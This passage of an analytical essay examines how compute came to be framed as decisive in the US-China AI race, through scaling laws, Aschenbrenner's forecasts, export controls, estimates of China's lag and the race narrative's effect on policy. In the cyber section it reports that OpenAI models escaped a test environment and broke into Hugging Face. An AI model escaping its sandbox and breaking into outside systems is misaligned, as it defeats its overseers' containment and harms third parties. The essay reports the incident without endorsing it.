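If changes in who counts as an enemy matter at least as much as what the enemy buys, narratives have more room to influence spending, because part of a strategic narrative is naming the rival. But the studies measure hostility without explaining its causes, and a border war or a coup can create an enemy without any theory about where power lies. The studies also cover mostly poorer countries and measure total budgets, so they reveal little about the choice of weapons. Brazil's switch from small battleships to dreadnoughts, or Britain's from bombers to fighters, might barely change a country's total spending.

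## How did computing power come to be called the decisive resource?

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that the leader in AI would rule the world, and offered to share Russia's discoveries as it already shared nuclear technology. He did not say what a country should acquire in order to lead. Mahan had told his readers to buy battleships, but a minister who believed Putin could have hired mathematicians, collected medical records or bought chips. The first popular answer was data, but over the next seven years many influential American writers on AI settled on chips.

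### From data to compute

The British mathematician Clive Humby called data "the new oil" in 2006, and by 2017 business journalists were widely repeating the phrase. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's business in China, gave it a geopolitical meaning in *AI Superpowers* (2018). He thought researchers had already made the great discovery, deep learning, and companies now had to apply it. Once a company had enough computing power and competent engineers, the amount of data would decide whose AI was better. Lee compared China to Saudi Arabia because it had more internet users than any other country, and they paid for meals and bicycle rides by phone, leaving a record each time.

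If data is the decisive resource, privacy rules put a country at a disadvantage. Mark Zuckerberg testified to the US Senate in 2018 because a political consultancy had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. According to Transformer, he told senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would make the country fall behind Chinese competitors.

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes to predict the next piece of a text. Provided that the model and its training data grew too, the prediction error L fell smoothly as the compute C used in training increased, roughly as

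L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Each tenfold increase in compute cut the remaining error by about 11 per cent, so each improvement cost about ten times as much as the last. But a company could now estimate how well a larger model would predict text before paying for it. The formula doesn't show how low the error must fall before a model can write good software or help to win a war.

Data still mattered. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that developers had been training their largest models on too little text. But compute was the input that a government could most easily keep from a rival, because very few companies could make advanced chips, while any company could collect text from the internet.

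Ben Buchanan, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described AI in 2020 as a triad of algorithms, data and computing power, and pointed out that each required different policies. He later became a White House adviser. According to a WIRED report that Transformer cites, his work helped lead to the export controls of October 2022.

The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, emphasized more than one resource. In its final report in 2021, it called the lack of skilled people the government's most conspicuous AI deficit. It also wanted America to stay two generations ahead of China in chips and to tighten export controls on the machines that make them.

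### The argument for building at once

Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, assembled a single argument that leads from the growth of compute to the survival of democracy.

It starts from the claim that compute yields capability. He compared GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, to a preschooler, and GPT-4, released in 2023, to a clever high-school student. By his estimate, the physical compute behind leading models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were making each unit of it about three times as productive every year. Together these trends multiplied "effective compute" by ten each year. He expected another 100,000-fold gain in the four years after GPT-4, which could produce AI able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027. (Four years at tenfold a year give only 10,000-fold, so his figure needs some acceleration or a fifth year.)

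By this estimate, physical compute accounts for only about half of the growth. Aschenbrenner predicted that algorithmic breakthroughs would soon matter more than a cluster of chips ten or a hundred times larger, and he thought protecting these breakthroughs was more important than export controls. Citing him for the view that compute alone is decisive leaves out much of his account.

Once AI could do AI research, he thought, data centres could run hundreds of millions of automated researchers, which might compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year. A small lead could then grow quickly, because the leader's AI would be improving itself while the follower still relied on people.

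In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with what he describes as a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30. He thinks such a lead could overcome even nuclear deterrence, for instance if better sensors located an enemy's submarines and swarms of tiny drones sabotaged its missiles. This conclusion depends on how much superintelligence speeds up military progress. If it only doubled the pace, a three-year lead would be worth six years, and great powers have survived gaps of that size.

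His argument also depends on a hostile rival being close behind. In 2024 he thought China's best models were no better than those of second-tier American companies. But China could make chips on a 7-nanometre process, as advanced as the one used for Nvidia's A100, and he judged that Huawei's chip was only two to three times worse in performance for the money than the equivalent Nvidia chip. In the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as America has in total. He also expected China to steal American algorithms unless the laboratories improved their security.

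He thought Beijing would try to build AGI once it understood what was at stake, and that Washington should assume a full effort. He did not claim that Beijing was already trying. His main evidence for what the rival will do is the size of the prize. In the earlier game between two states, readers who accept his argument would both raise V, the value of the prize, and lower p, the chance that the rival shows restraint. News from China can hardly refute him, because a year without a Chinese AGI programme may only mean that Beijing doesn't yet understand what is at stake.

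Aschenbrenner therefore argued that America had to build now. He expected a trillion-dollar training cluster by about 2030 that would draw 100 gigawatts, a fifth of current American electricity generation. He thought power would be a tighter limit than chips, but calculated that about 1,200 new gas wells and $100 billion of power plants could supply the cluster. The obstacles he saw were climate commitments and slow permits. He predicted that the government would have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He also argued that haste would make AI safer, since a country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-month lead, could pause for safety work.

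*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, compares Aschenbrenner's reasoning to a series circuit, in which one failed component stops the current. If four premises each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41 per cent. But a government might well act on a 41 per cent chance of permanent defeat. The step from the premises to a policy of building faster may be weaker. Building faster adds little to America's lead if a rival can copy each advance within months or speeds up in response.

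### From essays to official language

Amodei, who had co-written the 2020 paper on scaling laws, gave a gentler version in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. In his "entente" strategy, which he credited to a RAND draft, a coalition of democracies would scale AI up quickly while keeping key chips from its rivals. As Transformer summarises it, authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or else face a superior AI-equipped military. Even a temporary lead might be enough if the coalition used it to win other countries over.

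A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. Altman had used the Manhattan Project in 2017 to describe something China was supposedly doing, and Aschenbrenner had used it to describe what he expected America to do. The commission also wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to armed forces.

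In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accepted nearly all of Aschenbrenner's premises but opposed such a programme. They took the race seriously. Schmidt had chaired the 2021 commission, and in January 2025 Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI war". They agreed that superintelligence might let one state dominate the others, and argued that rivals would therefore sabotage any project that came close to building it. They named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They advised America to track advanced chips as carefully as states track nuclear material, and to make more of them at home.

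The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by describing a race for "global dominance", but it bases dominance on having the largest AI ecosystem. Whoever has it would set global standards. An ecosystem includes chips and data centres as well as the customers around the world who use them.

The National Security Strategy followed late in the year. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes it as saying that AI "will decide the future of military power". The original sentence also applies those words to quantum computing and autonomous systems, and adds the energy needed to run them, so the quotation narrows a claim about several technologies to one about AI.

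Some of the restatements of 2026 also name other resources alongside compute. In February the Middle East Institute (2026), another Washington think tank, wrote that "the fusion of capital, energy, and compute will define national power". Some military writing has stayed closer to Aschenbrenner, even in vocabulary. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" with which the "Free World" could win the AGI race and avoid destroying itself.

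In a CSIS essay, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen agree that America should invest in compute and energy at home. But they argue that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat, because America has nuclear weapons. Their disagreement with Aschenbrenner here is about whether a lead in AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. If it can't, falling behind would hurt America but not threaten its survival.

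### How the forecasts have been graded

Aschenbrenner put dates on many of his claims, and at least three people or sites graded them in the first half of 2026. He did well on compute and energy. Jamie Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026) found in March that infrastructure investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of his forecasts. Revenue was behind, at no more than $60 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion he had predicted by mid-2026.

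*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which checks his predictions against events up to May, credits him with foreseeing that models would improve by working on a problem for longer. He predicted this four months before OpenAI released its first model of that kind. The paper also credits his predictions about electricity supply. Buyers of the largest gas turbines now wait up to six years, and Meta has ordered ten gas plants for a data-centre complex planned at 7.5 gigawatts.

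His political forecasts have done much worse. By May, the leading AI companies had not merged into a national project, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies was developing AGI together. He had expected Washington to guard its technology more closely, but it loosened export controls and authorised 70,000 advanced chips for companies in the Gulf, where he had warned against building. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later, so these verdicts are provisional. According to the essay, compute and power are easier to forecast because they follow fairly regular trends, whereas political outcomes depend on elections and coalitions.

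In a scorecard also called *Situational Awareness*, Edison (2026) rated three of Aschenbrenner's main predictions as on track in June, two as open, including AGI by 2027, and two as too early to judge. The only clear failure was the prediction that open-source models, which anyone can download, would fade while American companies kept their algorithms to themselves. Edison put the best Chinese open models three to six months behind the frontier.

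That failure weakens the rest of the argument, because a lead is a poor basis for lasting dominance if others can download comparable models a few months later. A commenter on the scorecard replied that open models were still far behind and that investors evidently believed in the leaders' advantage. Edison answered that investors only need the leading companies to be first, whereas the geopolitical argument depends on the technology staying scarce. This is a good answer unless AI research compounds as fast as Aschenbrenner expected, in which case even a few months' lead might be decisive.

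These gradings are weaker evidence than independent ones would be, because Harris had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, do most of the analysis, and Edison also relied heavily on Claude and drew on Harris's results. The gradings also can't test the most important premises. More chips and power plants confirm a forecast about investment, but companies would build them for profit even if superintelligence gave nobody a decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner had expected the state to take charge as the build-up grew, but so far companies have built on a vast scale without the state doing so.

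Forecasting investment can also help bring it about. According to Fortune (2026), Aschenbrenner now runs a multibillion-dollar hedge fund based on the principles in his essay, with large bets on power generation. The fund can't have added much to total investment, since Amazon alone invested $100 billion in 2025 according to the CSIS essay, but other investors read Aschenbrenner's essay too.

### Rival accounts of what is decisive

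Other writers and officials expect AI to matter enormously but think power comes from something other than compute. The table shows which policies would make sense for a government that held each belief.

| What is decisive | Why it would decide who leads | What the state should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute for the most advanced AI** | The first to reach superintelligence dominates | Build at home, deny chips to rivals, guard the laboratories |
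| **Worldwide adoption** | Other countries come to depend on the leader's technology and standards | Sell chips and models widely |
| **Energy** | Data centres can't run without it | Approve power plants faster, or build where energy is abundant |
| **Talent** | Researchers find the algorithms that make compute go further | Train researchers and admit foreign ones |
| **Manufacturing and minerals** | Suppliers can cut others off | Subsidise factories, secure minerals, keep suppliers friendly |

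Within the American government, the main alternative to compute as the decisive resource has been adoption. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". According to Transformer, he thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Amodei thinks selling China those chips helps it build powerful AI first. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. If AGI is far off, the United States gains less by withholding chips and more by winning customers.

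"American AI dominance" can refer to either goal, much as Mahan used "sea power" for both warships and trade. Nvidia argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The argument may be right, but Nvidia sells the chips and so has a commercial interest in making it.

People who think energy is decisive disagree about where to build data centres, because they differ on how far America can trust the Gulf states. A report by the Middle East Institute argues that the Gulf's oil, gas, renewables and nuclear power give it a structural advantage over places short of energy, such as the European Union. In its account, the Gulf would become a third great centre of compute, after America and China, and would add to American strength by aligning with American companies. Aschenbrenner also worried about energy, but he feared that Gulf rulers might seize the data centres or let China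 steal the models. He compared making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and putting AGI data centres abroad to storing nuclear weapons there.

Aschenbrenner's own numbers give some support to the case for talent. If better algorithms can improve AI as much as a cluster ten or a hundred times larger, the few people able to find them matter as much as a great many chips. But a government that recruits researchers worldwide will find it harder to impose the secrecy he wanted. Lonergan and Jensen, by contrast, argue in the CSIS essay that the Trump administration's immigration restrictions and threats to universities conflict with building American AI power.

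Much of the supply chain for computing power lies outside America. Companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands have chipmaking skills that America can't easily reproduce. China controls 98 per cent of the world's gallium supply and processes 90 per cent of its rare earths, and it briefly restricted exports of critical minerals during a trade dispute with Washington. A government that worries mainly about compute may see export controls as a low-risk way to hold China back, but one that worries about minerals has to consider Chinese retaliation.

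Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, doubts that today's models will last. In Lonergan and Jensen's summary, he expects power to come from new designs built around models of how the world works, which different developers can combine, rather than from hoarding infrastructure. A government that agreed with him would fund open research into those designs and be in less of a hurry to fill data centres with current chips.

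## Is computing power in fact where national power lies?

If compute does decide who leads the world, governments would compete for it even without the narrative, because their own engineers and generals would tell them what it was worth. If it doesn't, a government that races for compute on those grounds has made a mistake, and the narrative may be one reason for it. The narrative is true only if more compute produces more capable AI, a lead in capability lasts, and that lead gives a state power that its rivals can't get another way.

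### From chips to capable models

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests of AI models into one index of capability. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this technique have gained only 6 points a year. Much of the recent progress therefore came from a change of method. But a model that reasons at length needs more chips to produce each answer, so the new method didn't make compute less useful.

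Comparing America with China gives a rough idea of what compute is worth. America has about 16 times China's AI computing power, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, published by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI. Researchers estimate that this alone should put China about 13 months behind. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of America's advantage is worth about three months. Doubling it again, to 32 times, would be enormously expensive and would set China back only about three more months.

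These figures also imply a rate of improvement in algorithms. If China uses the same methods on a sixteenth of the chips, it reaches America's present level once extra chips and better algorithms have together multiplied its effective compute by 16. For that to happen in 13 months, effective compute has to grow about thirteenfold a year, a little faster than Aschenbrenner's tenfold. If physical compute triples each year, as he thought, algorithms have to become more than four times as efficient each year. The researchers may have assumed similar growth rates, so the agreement is only weak confirmation.

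Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under Biden, thinks the American advantage will grow. In the ChinaTalk interview *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he argues that what matters is a country's total computing power, the quality of its chips multiplied by their quantity. Huawei's published plans included no chip as good as Nvidia's H100 until late 2027, five years after the H100 came out. By then Nvidia expected to sell a chip 26 times as powerful as Huawei's best. McGuire calculated that Huawei would have to make about 200 million chips in 2027 to match the computing power of Nvidia's output, which he considers impossible.

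80,000 Hours estimates that America produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. By the same arithmetic, China would be about 18 months behind if it could use only what it made. But it can also use American chips, which will provide about two-thirds of its AI computing power by the end of 2027. It buys some legally and smuggles others, and its companies rent many more abroad. Tencent rents from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia chips in Norway. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on servers they had rented there.

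Countries can rent computing power from abroad, which Germany could not have done with British battleships. A country's compute might therefore mean the chips it makes, the chips on its soil or the chips its companies use, and these give very different totals. Renting leaves the renter exposed, because the owner's government can order the owner to stop. So America's position in chips gives it some power over China, though so far it has not stopped China from staying close in AI.

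### How long a lead lasts

The table gives recent estimates of how close the followers are. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DeepSeek's figure comes from its own technical paper, as quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) covers Stanford University's AI Index. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) covers a Bloomberg Intelligence report. Open-weight models are models that can be downloaded.

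| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI** | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| **CAISI**, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| **DeepSeek**, in CFR | DeepSeek V4 and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| **Epoch AI** | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| **Stanford**, in Caixin Global, April 2026 | Top Chinese and American models | 2.7 per cent |
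| **Bloomberg Intelligence**, in The Business Times, October 2026 | Top Chinese and American models | 3 per cent |

The race looks closer when the gap is measured in percentages than in months. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure comes from a test on which DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. A small difference in scores can take a long time to make up, and only three of the top fifteen models on that test were Chinese. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the choice of test: Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 per cent in May, a month after Stanford put it at 2.7 per cent.

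Estimates in months have a different weakness. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that companies release models at irregular intervals and that two models rarely have exactly the same score. An analyst can match the follower's model to the leader's model with the next higher or next lower score, or draw smooth lines through both series, and the results can differ by months. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models at four months and at 8 points on its index, but at 14 points a year, the frontier would take about seven months to gain 8 points.

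Benchmarks may also understate how far the followers are behind. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many AI companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. It says that GLM-5.3, a strong Chinese model, earned its scores but is probably narrower than its American rivals. Six to eight months is still the best-supported range for the Chinese lag, but in late November Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could increase it to nine months.

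Distillation is the main reason China is closer than its chips would suggest. In distillation, a company asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that 80,000 Hours cites, estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap and helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a fourfold increase, or two doublings, accounts for half of the 13 months.

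A company that trains its model on a rival model's answers can follow closely but can't easily overtake, because it needs a better model to copy. The leader could keep its best models to itself, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next ones. Espionage could do more damage to a lead than distillation. Soviet spies shortened the American lead in atomic bombs, and a spy who stole the files of a finished AI model would immediately eliminate the lead in that model. The thief would still need chips to run the model for millions of users, and more to develop its successor.

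### What a few months are worth

Cyber operations provide the strongest evidence that a short lead can matter. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes Anthropic's Mythos, a model released to a limited group in 2026, as able to find and exploit large numbers of zero-day vulnerabilities by itself. These are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A state can use such a model without first building factories or training an army. If America has it seven months before China, American companies can find and fix flaws in their own software while American spies look for flaws in China's. The next model may find flaws that this one missed, so the advantage can recur for as long as the lead lasts.

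According to the same report, China will have comparable capability within months, so America has to use its advantage quickly. A state also may not fully control such models. In another example from the report, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The breach showed how much damage the models could do, but it didn't serve the American government's aims.

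AI has also changed conventional war. In February 2026, according to oiip, American planners used Maven, a targeting system partly powered by Claude, to select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. In tests, a Maven team of 20 people had matched the 2,000-person targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war. Maven makes targeting much faster, but hitting more targets doesn't guarantee a better peace.

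Running Maven took little compute. At its peak it processed about 20 billion tokens (fragments of text) a day, roughly as many as 80,000 heavy civilian users. ByteDance's chatbot alone has about 380 million monthly users. Training Claude had taken far more compute, but a state with access to a good model could probably fight this way without leading the world in data centres. Ukraine's newest drones need even less, since they recognise and follow targets with small onboard computers. These examples are much stronger evidence that AI matters in war than that the country with the most compute wins.

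The economic evidence is weaker still. CSIS notes that AI-related investment contributed more to American growth than consumer spending did in the first half of 2025, but that measures the building of data centres, not their usefulness. Caixin Global reports that the Stanford index puts productivity gains from AI at 14 to 50 per cent. These must be gains in particular kinds of work, because gains that large across a whole economy would produce an unprecedented boom. In the same index, robots succeeded in only about 12 per cent of real-world tasks.

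### Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, would expect slow economic effects. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that great powers rise by spreading a general-purpose technology, one that is useful in almost every industry, as electricity is, through their economies faster than others do. He disputes the older theory that a country rises by dominating the newest industries. If Ding is right, a few months' lead in AI models matters little in a process that takes decades.

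*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews Ding's evidence from three industrial revolutions. In the first, many British industries adopted machinery, helped by a large class of engineers, some of whom learned their trade at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes. In the second, Germany had the leading chemists, but American manufacturers spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and America became the most productive economy. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and the older theory predicted that it would overtake America. But American businesses adopted computers more widely, and American productivity rose rapidly in the 1990s.

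According to Ding, the successful countries did well because they trained a broad base of ordinary engineers. He also tests the link between software engineering skills and computerisation across a larger group of countries. He thinks America is better placed than China in AI because its engineering skills are more widespread. He complains that American policymakers are preoccupied with stopping inventions from leaking to China, and warns that turning away Chinese students would shrink America's own pool of AI engineers.

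Japan is Ding's most useful case, because the two theories predicted different outcomes. David Kang, one of the reviewers, objects that Japan had too few people to match America whatever it did with computers, and that its politicians later avoided the reforms it needed. Ding replies that in the early 1990s Japan's GDP reached 71 per cent of America's and its GDP per head about 85 per cent. Those two figures can't use the same prices, because a country with half of America's population and 85 per cent of its income per head would have an economy only a little over 40 per cent as large. Kang is probably right that Japan was never close to overtaking America in total output, but its size doesn't explain why its productivity stopped catching up.

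Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out that Ding doesn't specify in advance which kinds of training work. If we recognise good institutions only by the technology's spread, his explanation is circular. Daniel Drezner similarly argues that general-purpose technologies are easy to identify a century later but hard to identify at the time. He also doubts that politicians will plan for benefits that arrive decades after they leave office. Ding answers that researchers can spot some candidates early, for example by counting how many kinds of patent mention a technology, and that governments can at least use his theory to learn what to avoid.

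The historian Victor Seow asks how states would know whether a technology had spread. China's "AI+" plan shows the difficulty. Its target is for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027, but Rhodium Group finds the plan's targets vague and hard to quantify. Officials can easily report that they have met a vague target.

Even if Ding is right about history, compute may matter for diffusion too. A hospital that consults an AI about every patient uses chips every day, and McGuire expects that China won't be able to meet its own demand for chips. Cheap open-weight models ease the shortage, and even American companies now use them for routine work to save money. A government that accepted Ding's theory would still want plenty of chips, but it would care more about how many businesses could use them than about whose model was currently the best.

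### AI that builds AI

Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might be an exception, because it can replace workers and so drive its own spread. Engineers took decades to redesign factories around electric motors, but AI might do the equivalent redesign itself. Aschenbrenner went further and expected automated researchers to make a short lead decisive.

A short lead does not automatically become permanent in this way. Suppose America reaches the point at which AI does most AI research seven months before China, and research then goes three times as fast. In those seven months, America makes as much progress as it used to make in 21. Then China reaches the same point and speeds up too. America's lead in capability is now three times as large, but China still reaches each stage seven months later. This remains true however fast research becomes, provided that each country's progress depends only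 on the quality of its own AI.

To gain a permanent lead, America would have to do something decisive in the seven months, such as disabling China's data centres, or have some further advantage. Having sixteen times as much compute would be an advantage because America could run many more automated researchers. It could also stop selling access to its best models, which would end most distillation. So the argument for compute becomes much stronger if AI can automate AI research, but only if more chips speed that research up. The extra chips would help less if research is limited by a shortage of good ideas or by experiments that take months to run.

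American companies already use their models to help build the next ones. CFR suggests that this feedback loop may be widening the gap with China, and points to large improvements in Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. But Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced in a straight line on its index since September 2024, whereas an accelerating loop should make the line curve upwards. The index is an artificial scale, though, so a steady rise could hide accelerating effects in the world. The estimates of China's lag don't show American models pulling away either. The loop may have begun, but it isn't yet strong enough to widen the gap on these measures.

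### The case for restraint

In a CSIS essay, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen ask how much an American lead would matter even if it lasted. They recommend a grand strategy of restraint, meaning fewer military commitments abroad and less coercion in trade. They favour light regulation and cheap energy for AI companies, and don't want America to build AI more slowly.

In their view, a gap between America and a rival matters only if it is large enough to endanger American security, and America's nuclear weapons make that unlikely. They expect several centres of AI power to coexist, as several nuclear powers do. America could therefore worry less about Chinese progress and focus on its own economy and on the foreign partners that supply chips and minerals. If drones and software can replace some soldiers and staff officers, it could also spend less on defence without becoming weaker.

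oiip takes nearly the opposite view of the two great powers. It describes AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for America and China, with the best models, compute and talent among the main things that will decide which of them dominates. McGuire likewise wants as large a lead in chips as possible, because he expects its benefits to compound. But oiip also describes a "rubber-band" pattern in which open models repeatedly catch up with the frontier within months. It is hard to see how anyone wins a first-past-the-post contest while that continues, and the paper itself adds that it may not.

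A stronger reply to Lonergan and Jensen is that nuclear weapons deter only some kinds of attack. No president would threaten nuclear war over stolen designs or a few days without electricity, and Mythos suggests that AI will make such attacks easier. Lonergan and Jensen could answer that better software defences cost less than dominance. That is persuasive for most cyberattacks, but not if AI eventually lets a state find its enemy's missile submarines, as Aschenbrenner expects, because a gap that large would matter by Lonergan and Jensen's own test.

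Part of the disagreement is about what America should protect. Lonergan and Jensen ask whether an AI-powered China could threaten the American homeland. Someone who also wants America to defend Taiwan, or to remain the leading power in Asia, will worry about a much smaller Chinese advantage. Measuring chips or models cannot settle what America should protect.

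## Has the race narrative changed American spending and policy?

*When the Chips Are Down*, published in April 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how American technology companies have used the story of a race with China. One of the four summarised it in the Transformer article on Silicon Valley. The study covers the period from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, into Trump's second term. The article draws on newspaper advertisements, white papers, testimony to Congress and interviews with specialists on China.

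The table lists some of those who used the argument. It includes examples from Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

| Who | What they said | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| **Facebook**, 2018 | Breaking up the company would strengthen Chinese ones | No break-up, and freedom to develop facial recognition |
| **Scale AI**, 2023 | China was spending three times as much on AI | A bigger Pentagon budget for AI |
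| **Andreessen Horowitz**, 2024 | A Californian safety bill would let China take the lead | Defeat of the bill |
| **OpenAI**, 2025 | China's Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030 | More data centres, looser copyright rules, limits on state laws |
| **Anthropic**, 2025 | China was advancing towards powerful AI with military uses | Tighter chip controls, more energy, government testing of models |
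| **Nvidia**, 2025 | America wins by sharing its technology | Looser chip controls |

Anthropic and Nvidia both cited the race with China to argue for opposite policies on chips. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But officials also refused many company requests that invoked China, and we can't tell from the companies' statements which of the successful requests would have failed without that appeal.

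The critics also have connections. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, the foundation also funded several of the organisations that argued for restricting China's access to chips.

### The chip controls of October 2022

The export controls of 7 October 2022 are the American decision that best fits the causal hypothesis. They cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies was no longer enough and that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He was speaking at a summit held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt had set up to continue the work of his 2021 commission on AI.

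The officials most closely associated with the controls had believed for some time before the decision that compute was important. Transformer names Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny, who all had links to the same Georgetown research centre. None of them sold chips. Axios reporters later wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China, though this is weaker evidence than a cabinet paper would be.

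The belief that chips are easier to withhold than data or algorithms was enough to support the controls. The policy probably did not yet rest on the stronger belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world. Concern about AGI played some part, but according to Transformer, that idea became popular among officials only after ChatGPT, which came out a month after the controls. In public, the administration justified the controls by citing Chinese weapons programmes and surveillance.

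America would have restricted some chips even without the race narrative. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling processors for Chinese supercomputers that American officials linked to nuclear weapons research. From 2019 the first Trump administration restricted sales to Huawei and then to SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how these measures against particular firms grew into controls on whole categories of semiconductors. The belief that compute matters for everything AI can do gave the government a reason to restrict China as a whole. If it had worried only about nuclear weapons or Huawei, it could have kept restricting sales to individual organizations.

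Even so, the controls are a poor example of an arms race. They were meant to limit China's compute, and they didn't commit America to building more of its own. Whether they made China build more is a separate question.

### Selling chips to the rival

Under Trump, officials used the same race narrative to argue for exports. In May 2025 David Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" when he defended sending advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. American Global Strategies, a consultancy founded by Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien, made a similar argument in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, saying that the race was America's to lose and that trying to slow China down was likely to be counterproductive.

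Chip sales to China itself were harder to present as a way of beating China. In April 2025 the administration began to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls, and Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. In July the administration let sales resume. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that this angered national security experts in Washington. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 is an improved version of the H100, which Huawei didn't expect to match until late 2027.

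A government convinced that compute decides who rules the world would not have made this offer. Sacks's theory, that America wins if the world runs on its technology, can explain the decision to sell but has trouble explaining the 25 per cent charge. If Nvidia passes the charge on to its customers, American chips become more expensive in a market that Sacks wanted them to win. If Nvidia absorbs it, the company has less reason to sell there. The charge makes more sense if Trump wanted revenue, or wanted to help Nvidia without appearing to give something away, and he could have had either motive without any theory about AI and power.

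This is the best American evidence for the justification hypothesis, because the policy reversed while the talk of winning stayed the same. But the narrative may still have had an effect in 2022, because different people were making policy then. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan had since replaced officials who had spent years thinking about how to deny China chips. Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta and Amazon, and Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned against the Californian safety bill. In this case the narrative seems to have influenced policy mainly through people who believed a particular version of it and happened to hold the relevant jobs.

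### Safety rules as a handicap

Abiri calls the belief that a country should give up safety rules to win the race "Regulation Sacrifice". He says it assumes that a lead in AI will last, that regulation seriously slows development, and that the security gained from extra speed outweighs the added danger. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the idea that a lead will last, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.

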